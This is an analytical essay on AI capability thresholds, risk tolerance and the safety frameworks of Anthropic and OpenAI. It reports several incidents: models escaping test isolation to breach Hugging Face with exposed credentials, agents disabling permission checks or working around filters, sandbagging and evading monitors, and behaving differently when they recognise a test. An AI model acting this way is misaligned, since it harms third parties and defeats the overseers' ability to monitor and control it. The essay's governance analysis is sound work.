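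A company can also cite saturation as a reason to set aside a high score. In a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is not one of the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. This is a fair reading, since simulated people may well be easier to persuade than real ones, but an inconclusive result also can't support a claim that the model is below the threshold.

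### Models that recognize a test

Test results also mislead if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Mowshowitz describes an experiment from the August report in which Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue the highest score by any available means. On impossible coding tasks, the trained version cheated significantly less when Anthropic presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that holding back was the desired behaviour. Presenting the tasks this way made no significant difference to the model before the extra training.

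That test measured behaviour; the equivalent worry for capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic found no instances of sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But it also found that the model was among its most capable at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

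Anthropic's case about misaligned AI relies partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but objects that much of the evidence comes from tests, which a model with such capabilities might be able to recognize. Reassuring test results are therefore weaker evidence when a model does have strong covert capabilities, which is when accurate results matter most.

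Recognizing a test can also make a model behave more harmfully. Some of Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and the company later recreated the incidents in simulation. Anthropic found that in every recreated case, the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model may therefore look more dangerous in a test than it would be elsewhere. It may also do real damage because it wrongly believes its environment is simulated.

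### What changes the risk of an unchanged model

Capability is only one term in the simple formula for expected catastrophes, and the other terms can change even if the model does not.

Safeguards are the clearest case, because Anthropic sells the same model with two sets of them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, only to vetted people and organizations. Such filters can have a large effect. When a request set off the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5, the predecessor to Fable 5.1, it went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic measured Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks at roughly the level of Opus 4.8.

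But a developer may not know how strong its own safeguards are. Mowshowitz gathers from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is much better at finding new ways around Anthropic's filters than the company's other methods are. He doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible.

The number of users affects risk because more users usually means more would-be attackers. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, a model open to 50,000 people has an expected 0.05 attackers, and one open to 100 million has an expected 100. Vetting changes the proportion of attackers as well as the number of users. The number of users is therefore not enough to estimate risk, since access by the wrong 50 people could be worse than access by 50,000 office workers.

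Attackers' intent is harder to observe. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers malicious operations, from fraud to biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, the company's most capable. Stronger filters, restricted access, higher prices and undetected misuse could each explain this pattern.

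Figures from the August report give an idea of how much intent matters. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor attempts a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. The totals Mowshowitz quotes, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, would fit ten such actors.

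The higher total is 400 times the lower one. Differences in how likely anyone is to try and to use the result account for a factor of 40, and a model's help mainly affects the remaining factor of ten. Mowshowitz thinks the estimates for attempts and use are too low, at least if the actors include large states. Such disagreements can change the estimated risk as much as a new generation of models can, and capability tests cannot settle them.

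Society's defences can lower the risk from a model after its release. Google DeepMind already counts on them when it recommends only moderate security for models with dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical software flaws in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Once a program's owner fixes a flaw, an attacker with the same model can no longer exploit it. Until the flaws are fixed, however, a list of them would help any attacker who stole it. Defences may improve more slowly in biology, since Mowshowitz doubts that governments learned anything useful from COVID-19.

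The last factor is the model's tendency to misbehave, which can fall as its capability rises. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 on most tests and somewhat better behaved in its automated audit, though slightly less well behaved than Opus 5. In internal use, the company caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Even at that low rate, 100 million completions could include almost 10,000 such events.

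Tendencies are also harder to test than abilities. In Anthropic's study of its cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 seemed to be an outlier on measures such as recklessness, but Anthropic stressed that it is difficult to build tests that predict real-world behaviour. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests that evaluating the risk from misaligned systems may be intractable.

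### 133 million exchanges without filters

Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons work had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a flag intended for internal traffic had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Finding the affected traffic later required going back to the raw transcripts.

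Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors lacked screening that would have stopped even the less skilled attackers covered by the CB-1 threshold. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that a threat actor could probably have been hired by one of the vendors by applying for red-teaming work.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and deliberate red-teaming accounted for 378 of the other 440. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses and no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, though its strength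 depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

How much the gap raised the risk depends on how many attackers used it. Suppose that 50 million other people use the models, with filters that stop nine attempts in ten. If attackers were as common among contractors as among everyone else, the share of all attempts that succeed would rise only from 10% to about 10.1%. But attackers look for the easiest way in, and if all of them had known about the gap and found work with a vendor, the share would have risen to 100%. The true share was probably near 10.1%, since Anthropic itself didn't know about the gap and considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

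Anthropic was more worried that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic revised that report's rating of the risk from very low to low. A related failure on the same platforms supports the worry. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which for about two weeks gave them access to Mythos Preview without filters to block biological content. Mowshowitz finds the duration and scale of the mistakes more striking than the mistakes themselves.

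The capability rating served its narrow purpose throughout these eleven months. Anthropic had correctly decided that its models might cross the weapons threshold and needed filters. The models had the same abilities on the contractor platforms as everywhere else, and their rating would have been the same whether the filters were on, off or half working.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the break-in, was a highly capable research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had confined both models to an isolated environment and disabled certain safeguards so that the test results would reflect their true abilities.

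Starting on 8 July, the models, running as agents, exploited a flaw in an internal software service and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their test tasks, including solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, along with further flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems, to compromise part of its infrastructure and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

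Neither model had OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity, which Astra was the first to receive, in September. OpenAI was still measuring the relevant ability in the prototype when the model got out. A High rating would not have helped much either, because it calls for safeguards only before deployment and the company had no plans to deploy the prototype.

The models' ability was part of the cause, since a weaker model could not have found and exploited previously unknown flaws. This supports the idea behind capability thresholds. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same abilities in OpenAI's products, where OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The setting was different in July. The customer safeguards were off, the isolation failed, and the models went to great lengths to solve their tasks.

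There was also no attacker. Cyber thresholds usually concern how much a model helps people who want to do harm, and nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen. The simple formula would have put the added risk at zero because malicious groups made no attempts.

OpenAI also had warnings unrelated to capability ratings. In May, its agents began leaving notes for one another in the same internal service, and some used the service to get online. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents found another way out. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

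Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. The news led it to review its past tests, and it found an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Mowshowitz cites this against Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models misbehaved.

### Thresholds as early warnings

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that nobody meant them to measure risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds as marking capabilities that would pose "intolerable levels of risk in the absence of sufficient safeguards", so they leave out safeguards on purpose. The developer considers users, attackers and defences later, when it decides which safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic followed this division in its February Risk Report, which covered capabilities and mitigations under separate headings before assessing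 the overall risk.

The record on weapons supports the part about early warning. Anthropic put filters on Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, and by September 2026 it had said that a later model had that ability. If it had waited for proof, it would have had less time to build the filters and find their faults. Companies have shown similar caution in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 "a wider safety margin" and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out Critical abilities.

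For automated research, the margin is harder to judge. Anthropic describes a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a potential early warning that AI research could compound to produce the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold scale-up within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in the earlier illustration, the low end of that range is only a little more than three normal years' progress in one. A company could go from double to triple speed quite quickly, and Anthropic's most concrete tests have already stopped registering improvement.

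The claim that safeguard requirements cover the other factors is weaker. In Anthropic's case, the requirement was right and the company believed it was meeting it, but the filters weren't running on one set of platforms. Better checks on the safeguards could have fixed that without changing the threshold. OpenAI's case is harder to reconcile with the claim, because below Critical the requirement didn't apply to a model that the company was still testing and never meant to release. OpenAI has since set out plans for stronger isolation, monitoring and incident response in its research systems, which would help with any capable model, whatever its rating.

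A stated risk tolerance would not have revealed the missing filters either. If Anthropic had compared its residual risk with a numerical limit in February, as Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF calls for, it would have used an estimate that overlooked the contractor platforms. Having a risk rating made a difference after the discovery, because Anthropic could then correct it, and did. Its capability ratings stayed the same because the models had not changed.

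## Whether a threshold acts as a limit once a model crosses it

Even a correct capability rating restrains risk only through what the developer must do in response. A limit forbids the developer from continuing, while a trigger requires some action first. For example, a ten-tonne limit keeps an eleven-tonne lorry off a bridge, while a rule that lorries over ten tonnes must stop for inspection is a trigger. The inspection includes a limit if the inspector can turn lorries back, but if the inspector only records their weight, every lorry still crosses.

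A risk tolerance needs a limit, because Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF compares residual risk with the tolerance, and that comparison is pointless unless some result would stop the deployment. The limit doesn't have to be at the capability threshold. A company can put it on the safeguards instead, and be willing to release a model with any capabilities as long as its safeguards are good enough.

A threshold can serve as a limit if the developer defines the required safeguards well enough that a model could fail to have them, and rules out going ahead without them. "Do not release unless the filter stops 39 attempts in 40" meets both conditions, while "Test the filter and consider the results" meets neither. METR lists promises to halt development among the common elements of companies' policies, so many companies at least address the second condition, but they have more trouble defining the safeguards.

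In February 2026, an unclear requirement led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a model rated High for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the wording. The framework requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI explains the danger there by referring to models that can also act on their own for long periods. One can read that reference as a further condition or only as an explanation, and the two readings give opposite answers about whether the model needed the safeguards.

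### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI's Astra was a much bigger test, because it was the first model to reach the top level of the company's framework. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls, while allowing those that did to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

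OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and a significant number of other Astra workloads were still on hold. Under a new monitoring system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

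The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Constantin reports that it had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated that model. OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

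In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### What the framework required at Critical

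OpenAI rated Astra under version 2 of the framework, which dates from April 2025. The table compares what that version required, or led readers to expect, with what the company did.

| Version 2 at Critical | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that did not meet new controls and continued the rest |
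| Sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring during August |
| Sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment | Judged the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released the model two days later |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August but applied the existing version |

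In the first row, the framework calls for a "halt", but OpenAI slowed down instead. OpenAI has a defence, because the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had only failed to rule this out. By then it had already described the two ways such a model could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious users or through its own unauthorized actions, and the safeguards against each. On this reading, OpenAI never had to halt.

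This reading is possible but generous. Version 2 requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so the company was meant to act before a rating was confirmed. When Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability in Claude Opus 4, it applied the full safeguards for the higher level. The equivalent for OpenAI would have been to stop all development of Astra on 7 August until a Critical standard existed. The September announcement probably does not contain a standard, because it describes many measures but no test result that would have kept Astra from release.

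The same problem affects the phrase "sufficiently minimize", on which the framework mostly relies. A critic of version 2 complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the phrase "doesn't really say anything", because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement at any level of capability, and found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

In OpenAI's tests, which tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Other layers of protection should catch some of the remaining 8.5%. But a reader of the framework can't tell whether 91.5% was too low, barely enough or more than enough. OpenAI could have made the same claim that its safeguards were sufficient if Astra had refused only 75%.

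The evidence on misbehaviour was also mixed. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards targeted surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On release day, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks without being caught. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, and the framework has no rule for weighing a weakness in one safeguard against strength in another.

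Version 2 leaves that judgment to people inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions. The group can find the safeguards insufficient, so a limit exists in principle. Outsiders could learn where it lies only if the group turned a model down and OpenAI said why.

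The Critical threshold still delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted who could use the model's most dangerous abilities. It is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in. A later pause, from 20 September to 1 October, also followed an incident, in which an agent in training got through a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

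### The promised rewrite

OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework it published in May is a separate document about legal compliance. Two publications since August probably show where the rewrite is heading. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases as a goal and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

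On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

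These rules would fix a fault that the July break-in exposed, when most of the damage came from a prototype without a Critical rating. If every frontier training run has to meet a safety requirement, the company can protect itself without first guessing a model's abilities correctly.

The ability to stop an agent quickly helps only if someone uses it. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule from August applied to that alert, staff took much longer than it allows. The new reviews also appear to depend on OpenAI's judgment of what evidence is enough, as the old ones did.

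### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic once came closer to setting a real limit. Its early policy gave no number for acceptable risk but committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

The commitment always had an exception. GovAI explains that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be unconditional.

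Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. It turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any protections already in place.

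The policy's current version, 3.4, promises delay in two situations. Both concern models the policy calls "highly capable", which are those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
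| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily any delay |

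The third row is an inference from the gap between the first two, and it describes the situation that Anthropic's argument is about. Anthropic isn't bound to go ahead in that case. It writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of these commitments applies, a point it added in version 3.1. But it can keep a promise to consider pausing and still go ahead. A model that could replace rare weapons specialists but not research staff would not lead to a delay under the first two rows either.

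According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in its 10 November filing that it had met the automated research threshold. Whether a promise to delay now applies depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and on whether any particular model counts as "highly capable" when the company met the threshold through its overall pace.

### The reasons for the change, and the replies

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

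According to GovAI, the company had a second reason. If declaring a threshold crossed means paying for very costly safeguards or stopping work altogether, a company has an incentive not to declare it, and the public gets a misleading picture of the risk. This is a serious objection to hard limits that a company both sets and measures itself.

Later events fit the second reason fairly well. After dropping the commitment, Anthropic said outright that a model could help people make known weapons, and later that it had met the research threshold. But its models also became much more capable in those months, so it might have made both declarations under the old policy. OpenAI declared Astra Critical although its framework called for a halt, which suggests that the incentive can be overcome. However, as OpenAI applied the rule, the declaration delayed it by weeks rather than years.

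GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and pausing would have shown credibly that the company took the danger seriously. Publishing a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends deployment would not have the same effect. The researchers also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

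GovAI defends Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, explain why and publish more about the risk. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind its competitors. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI prefers dropping the promise partly because its researchers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

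Honesty is a good reason to prefer an accurate policy to a false one, but it doesn't make the accurate policy a limit. If GovAI's researchers were right to doubt the pause, Anthropic's old threshold was a weaker limit than it looked, and the new policy makes this explicit. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in explaining it that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". GovAI replies that a company which believes in the collective action problem should push harder for regulation. This is a good reply, since even a fair forecast of weak regulation is a reason to lobby for stronger rules.

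### When a revision raises the tolerance

A developer can also keep a limit in name but move it. Some changes are reasonable because the first thresholds were guesses. But a developer could make the same change because it has better measurements or because it has a greater appetite for risk, and the change alone doesn't show which.

In the simple model from earlier, with ten attempted attacks a year and no safeguards, a tolerance of 0.001 extra catastrophes a year permits an AI model to raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.0001. Suppose the company doubles the permitted rise to 0.0002. Its tolerance is still 0.001 if it has learned that there are only five attempts a year, but has doubled to 0.002 if there are still ten. An outsider who sees only the new threshold can't tell which has happened, and without a stated tolerance the company may not know either.

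Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed several times. According to GovAI, the policy had two levels before version 3.0. A model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

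Version 3.0 kept only the higher level, defined as compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It replaced the affirmative case with a recommendation that the industry make a "strong argument". A model that could do a junior researcher's job but not double the pace of progress therefore no longer triggered anything under this threshold. This change is hard to call a better measurement. Anthropic now writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements, which would partly fill the gap.

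Version 3.1, from April, changed how Anthropic decides whether the threshold is met. Anthropic called the edits mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" meant to match its original intent. The current text replaces the 2018–2024 baseline with the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, and the new pace has to be double that.

The choice of baseline can change the threshold substantially. As a hypothetical example, if AI improved ninefold a year on average from 2018 to 2024 and fifteenfold a year in its fastest extended period, doubling the average pace would require an 81-fold gain in a year, while doubling the fastest pace would require a 225-fold gain. The edits do not all favour Anthropic, though, because the current wording also counts acceleration that the company only expects, so the threshold can be reached sooner.

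The July revision, version 3.4, addressed a narrower case in which progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, perhaps because computing power became scarce, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. At the slower pace, ninefold progress would take two years (3 × 3 = 9), so the tools made progress twice as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because a steady overall pace gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration.

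The revised threshold is probably a better measure of runaway acceleration. But AI systems responsible for half the progress would be doing much of Anthropic's research and would have many chances to sabotage it, whatever the overall pace. The company covers that danger under its separate threshold for misaligned AI. The revision doesn't look like an attempt to avoid the threshold, since Anthropic declared four months later that the threshold had been met.

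The reason a company gives for changing a threshold is evidence of which kind of change it has made. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It said the original threshold had been a placeholder and that it no longer thought the ability, at that level, called for those safeguards. This is a claim about how dangerous the ability is, which others can dispute.

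On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first had to apply ASL-3 to a model. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to allow this, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument may well be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, before Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to any model.

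The company's procedure helps somewhat. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, which makes it possible to trace this history. The list does not include an estimate of how much more or less risk each edit allows.

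### Comparing oneself with competitors

A developer can also justify going ahead on the basis of marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what already exists. OpenAI has a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company.

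These are sensible conditions, but the ordinary rule in version 2 partly bypasses them. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it decides whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's carelessness can therefore count in a model's favour without a public announcement. Google DeepMind also lets its reviewers consider what other companies' models offer.

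Even the strict conditions allow safeguards to weaken gradually. Suppose five developers have equally capable models. Four have filters that let 5% of attempted attacks through, and the fifth has one that lets 20% through. If every attacker finds the weakest filter, 20% of attempts get through. The other four can relax their filters to 19% without raising that total. Each would still be more protective than the fifth and could truthfully report that it had added nothing to the overall risk.

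But before the four relaxed their filters, fixing the fifth company's would have cut the share from 20% to 5%, and afterwards it would cut the share only to 19%. No developer's marginal risk assessment would show this loss, because each developer compares its model with current conditions, not with those that a better rule for everyone could bring about.

If attackers don't switch models to get help, the assessments are wrong. With attempts spread evenly over the five models, the average share getting help would rise from 8% to 19.2%. A company therefore has to establish how freely attackers switch between models before it uses this argument, and it will be tempted to assume the answer.

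The argument from competitors is also much weaker for accidents and misaligned AI than for misuse. An attacker who already has one model may gain nothing from a second, but each additional company whose model might escape adds to the chance that one does. If five companies each run an independent 1% yearly risk of such a catastrophe, the total risk is about 4.9%, and it falls to about 3.9% if one of them stops. That company's marginal risk is therefore almost the same as its absolute risk, even though its four competitors run the same risk.

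Anthropic replies that the other four would not stay as they were. If a careful company stops, its customers, staff and influence may go to less careful ones. Suppose a careful company runs a 1% yearly risk and a careless one runs 3%, for a total of about 4%. If the careful company stops, total risk rises slightly if the careless one grows until its own risk reaches 4.5%, but falls if that risk reaches only 3.5%. Nobody has good estimates of this effect, and the company making the estimate loses money if the answer favours a pause.

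The effect of a pause also depends on its length. OpenAI held back parts of its work for weeks in August, at what it called "great cost", and still released Astra in early September. A developer can therefore pause briefly without losing its place at the frontier. A pause of a year or more, which some safeguards might need, could have the result Anthropic fears.

Anthropic has adopted rules against abusing the argument. When it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a comparison with other companies, it must explain the comparison, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only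 from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

These rules make a rising total harder to overlook, but they don't set a total at which Anthropic would stop. A limit on the total would have to bind several companies at once. Anthropic would like third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and for government measures to change the labs' incentives.

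## Stating acceptable risk directly, in numbers or in words

Capability thresholds can't be added up across companies, so a limit on the total risk from several developers would have to be stated in terms of risk itself. Researchers have proposed numerical limits of this kind, along with methods for estimating whether a model meets them. Anthropic publishes estimates in words such as "low" and "very low". Both approaches account for the likelihood of harm, which capability thresholds leave out. But a developer can publish an estimate of risk without stating how much risk it would accept.

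### Numerical limits and tiers

The simplest numerical tolerance is a single limit, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. This works badly when the estimate is rough. If assessors put the risk at 1 in 100,000 but could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction, they can't tell whether the model's risk exceeds the limit.

Risk tiers reduce this problem. A tier is a band of risk with its own required response, like the three bands in the UK's nuclear criterion. Caputo and colleagues proposed quantitative risk tiers in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues include them among the ways to give capability thresholds a stronger basis.

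Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company may release a model freely if the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000 and may not release it at all above 1 in 1,000. In between, the company needs extra safeguards and an outside assessor's approval. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 that could be wrong by a factor of eight runs from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 1,250. That whole range falls in the middle tier, so the company doesn't need a more precise estimate. It might need one if the estimate were near a boundary. Wide tiers also treat very different risks alike, since a model at 1 in 90,000 would face the same requirements as one at 1 in 1,100, which is about 80 times the risk.

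A tolerance can also describe a scenario in words and set a maximum probability for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses this combination as one of its criteria and scores OpenAI at 10% on it, because the company attaches no probabilities to the harms it describes.

Someone also has to choose the numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from UC Berkeley, drew on a roundtable in November 2024 and an online workshop that December. Developers do not have to follow its recommendations, and the participants, who came from universities, industry, civil society and government, did not necessarily endorse them.

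### From a scenario to a probability

A developer with a numerical risk limit needs a risk estimate to compare with it. Nuclear engineers rarely have data on whole accidents, so they break an accident into a chain of failures and estimate how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies this method to AI, and several other papers develop parts of it in more detail.

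*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has assessors begin by sampling the range of possible hazards, then trace chains of cause and effect in both directions. An assessor might start from a model's skill at writing software and work forwards to the damage that could follow, or start from a hospital that has lost its patient records and work backwards to what could have caused the loss. The two directions can reveal different routes to the same harm. Assessors follow a workbook and document their reasoning so that a reviewer can see where a number came from.

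The next step is to estimate the baseline risk without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from a set of cyberattack scenarios, first without AI and then with it. It separates AI's effect on how effective attacks are from its effects on their number and targets. This improves on the simple model of biological attacks used earlier, which held the number of attempts fixed.

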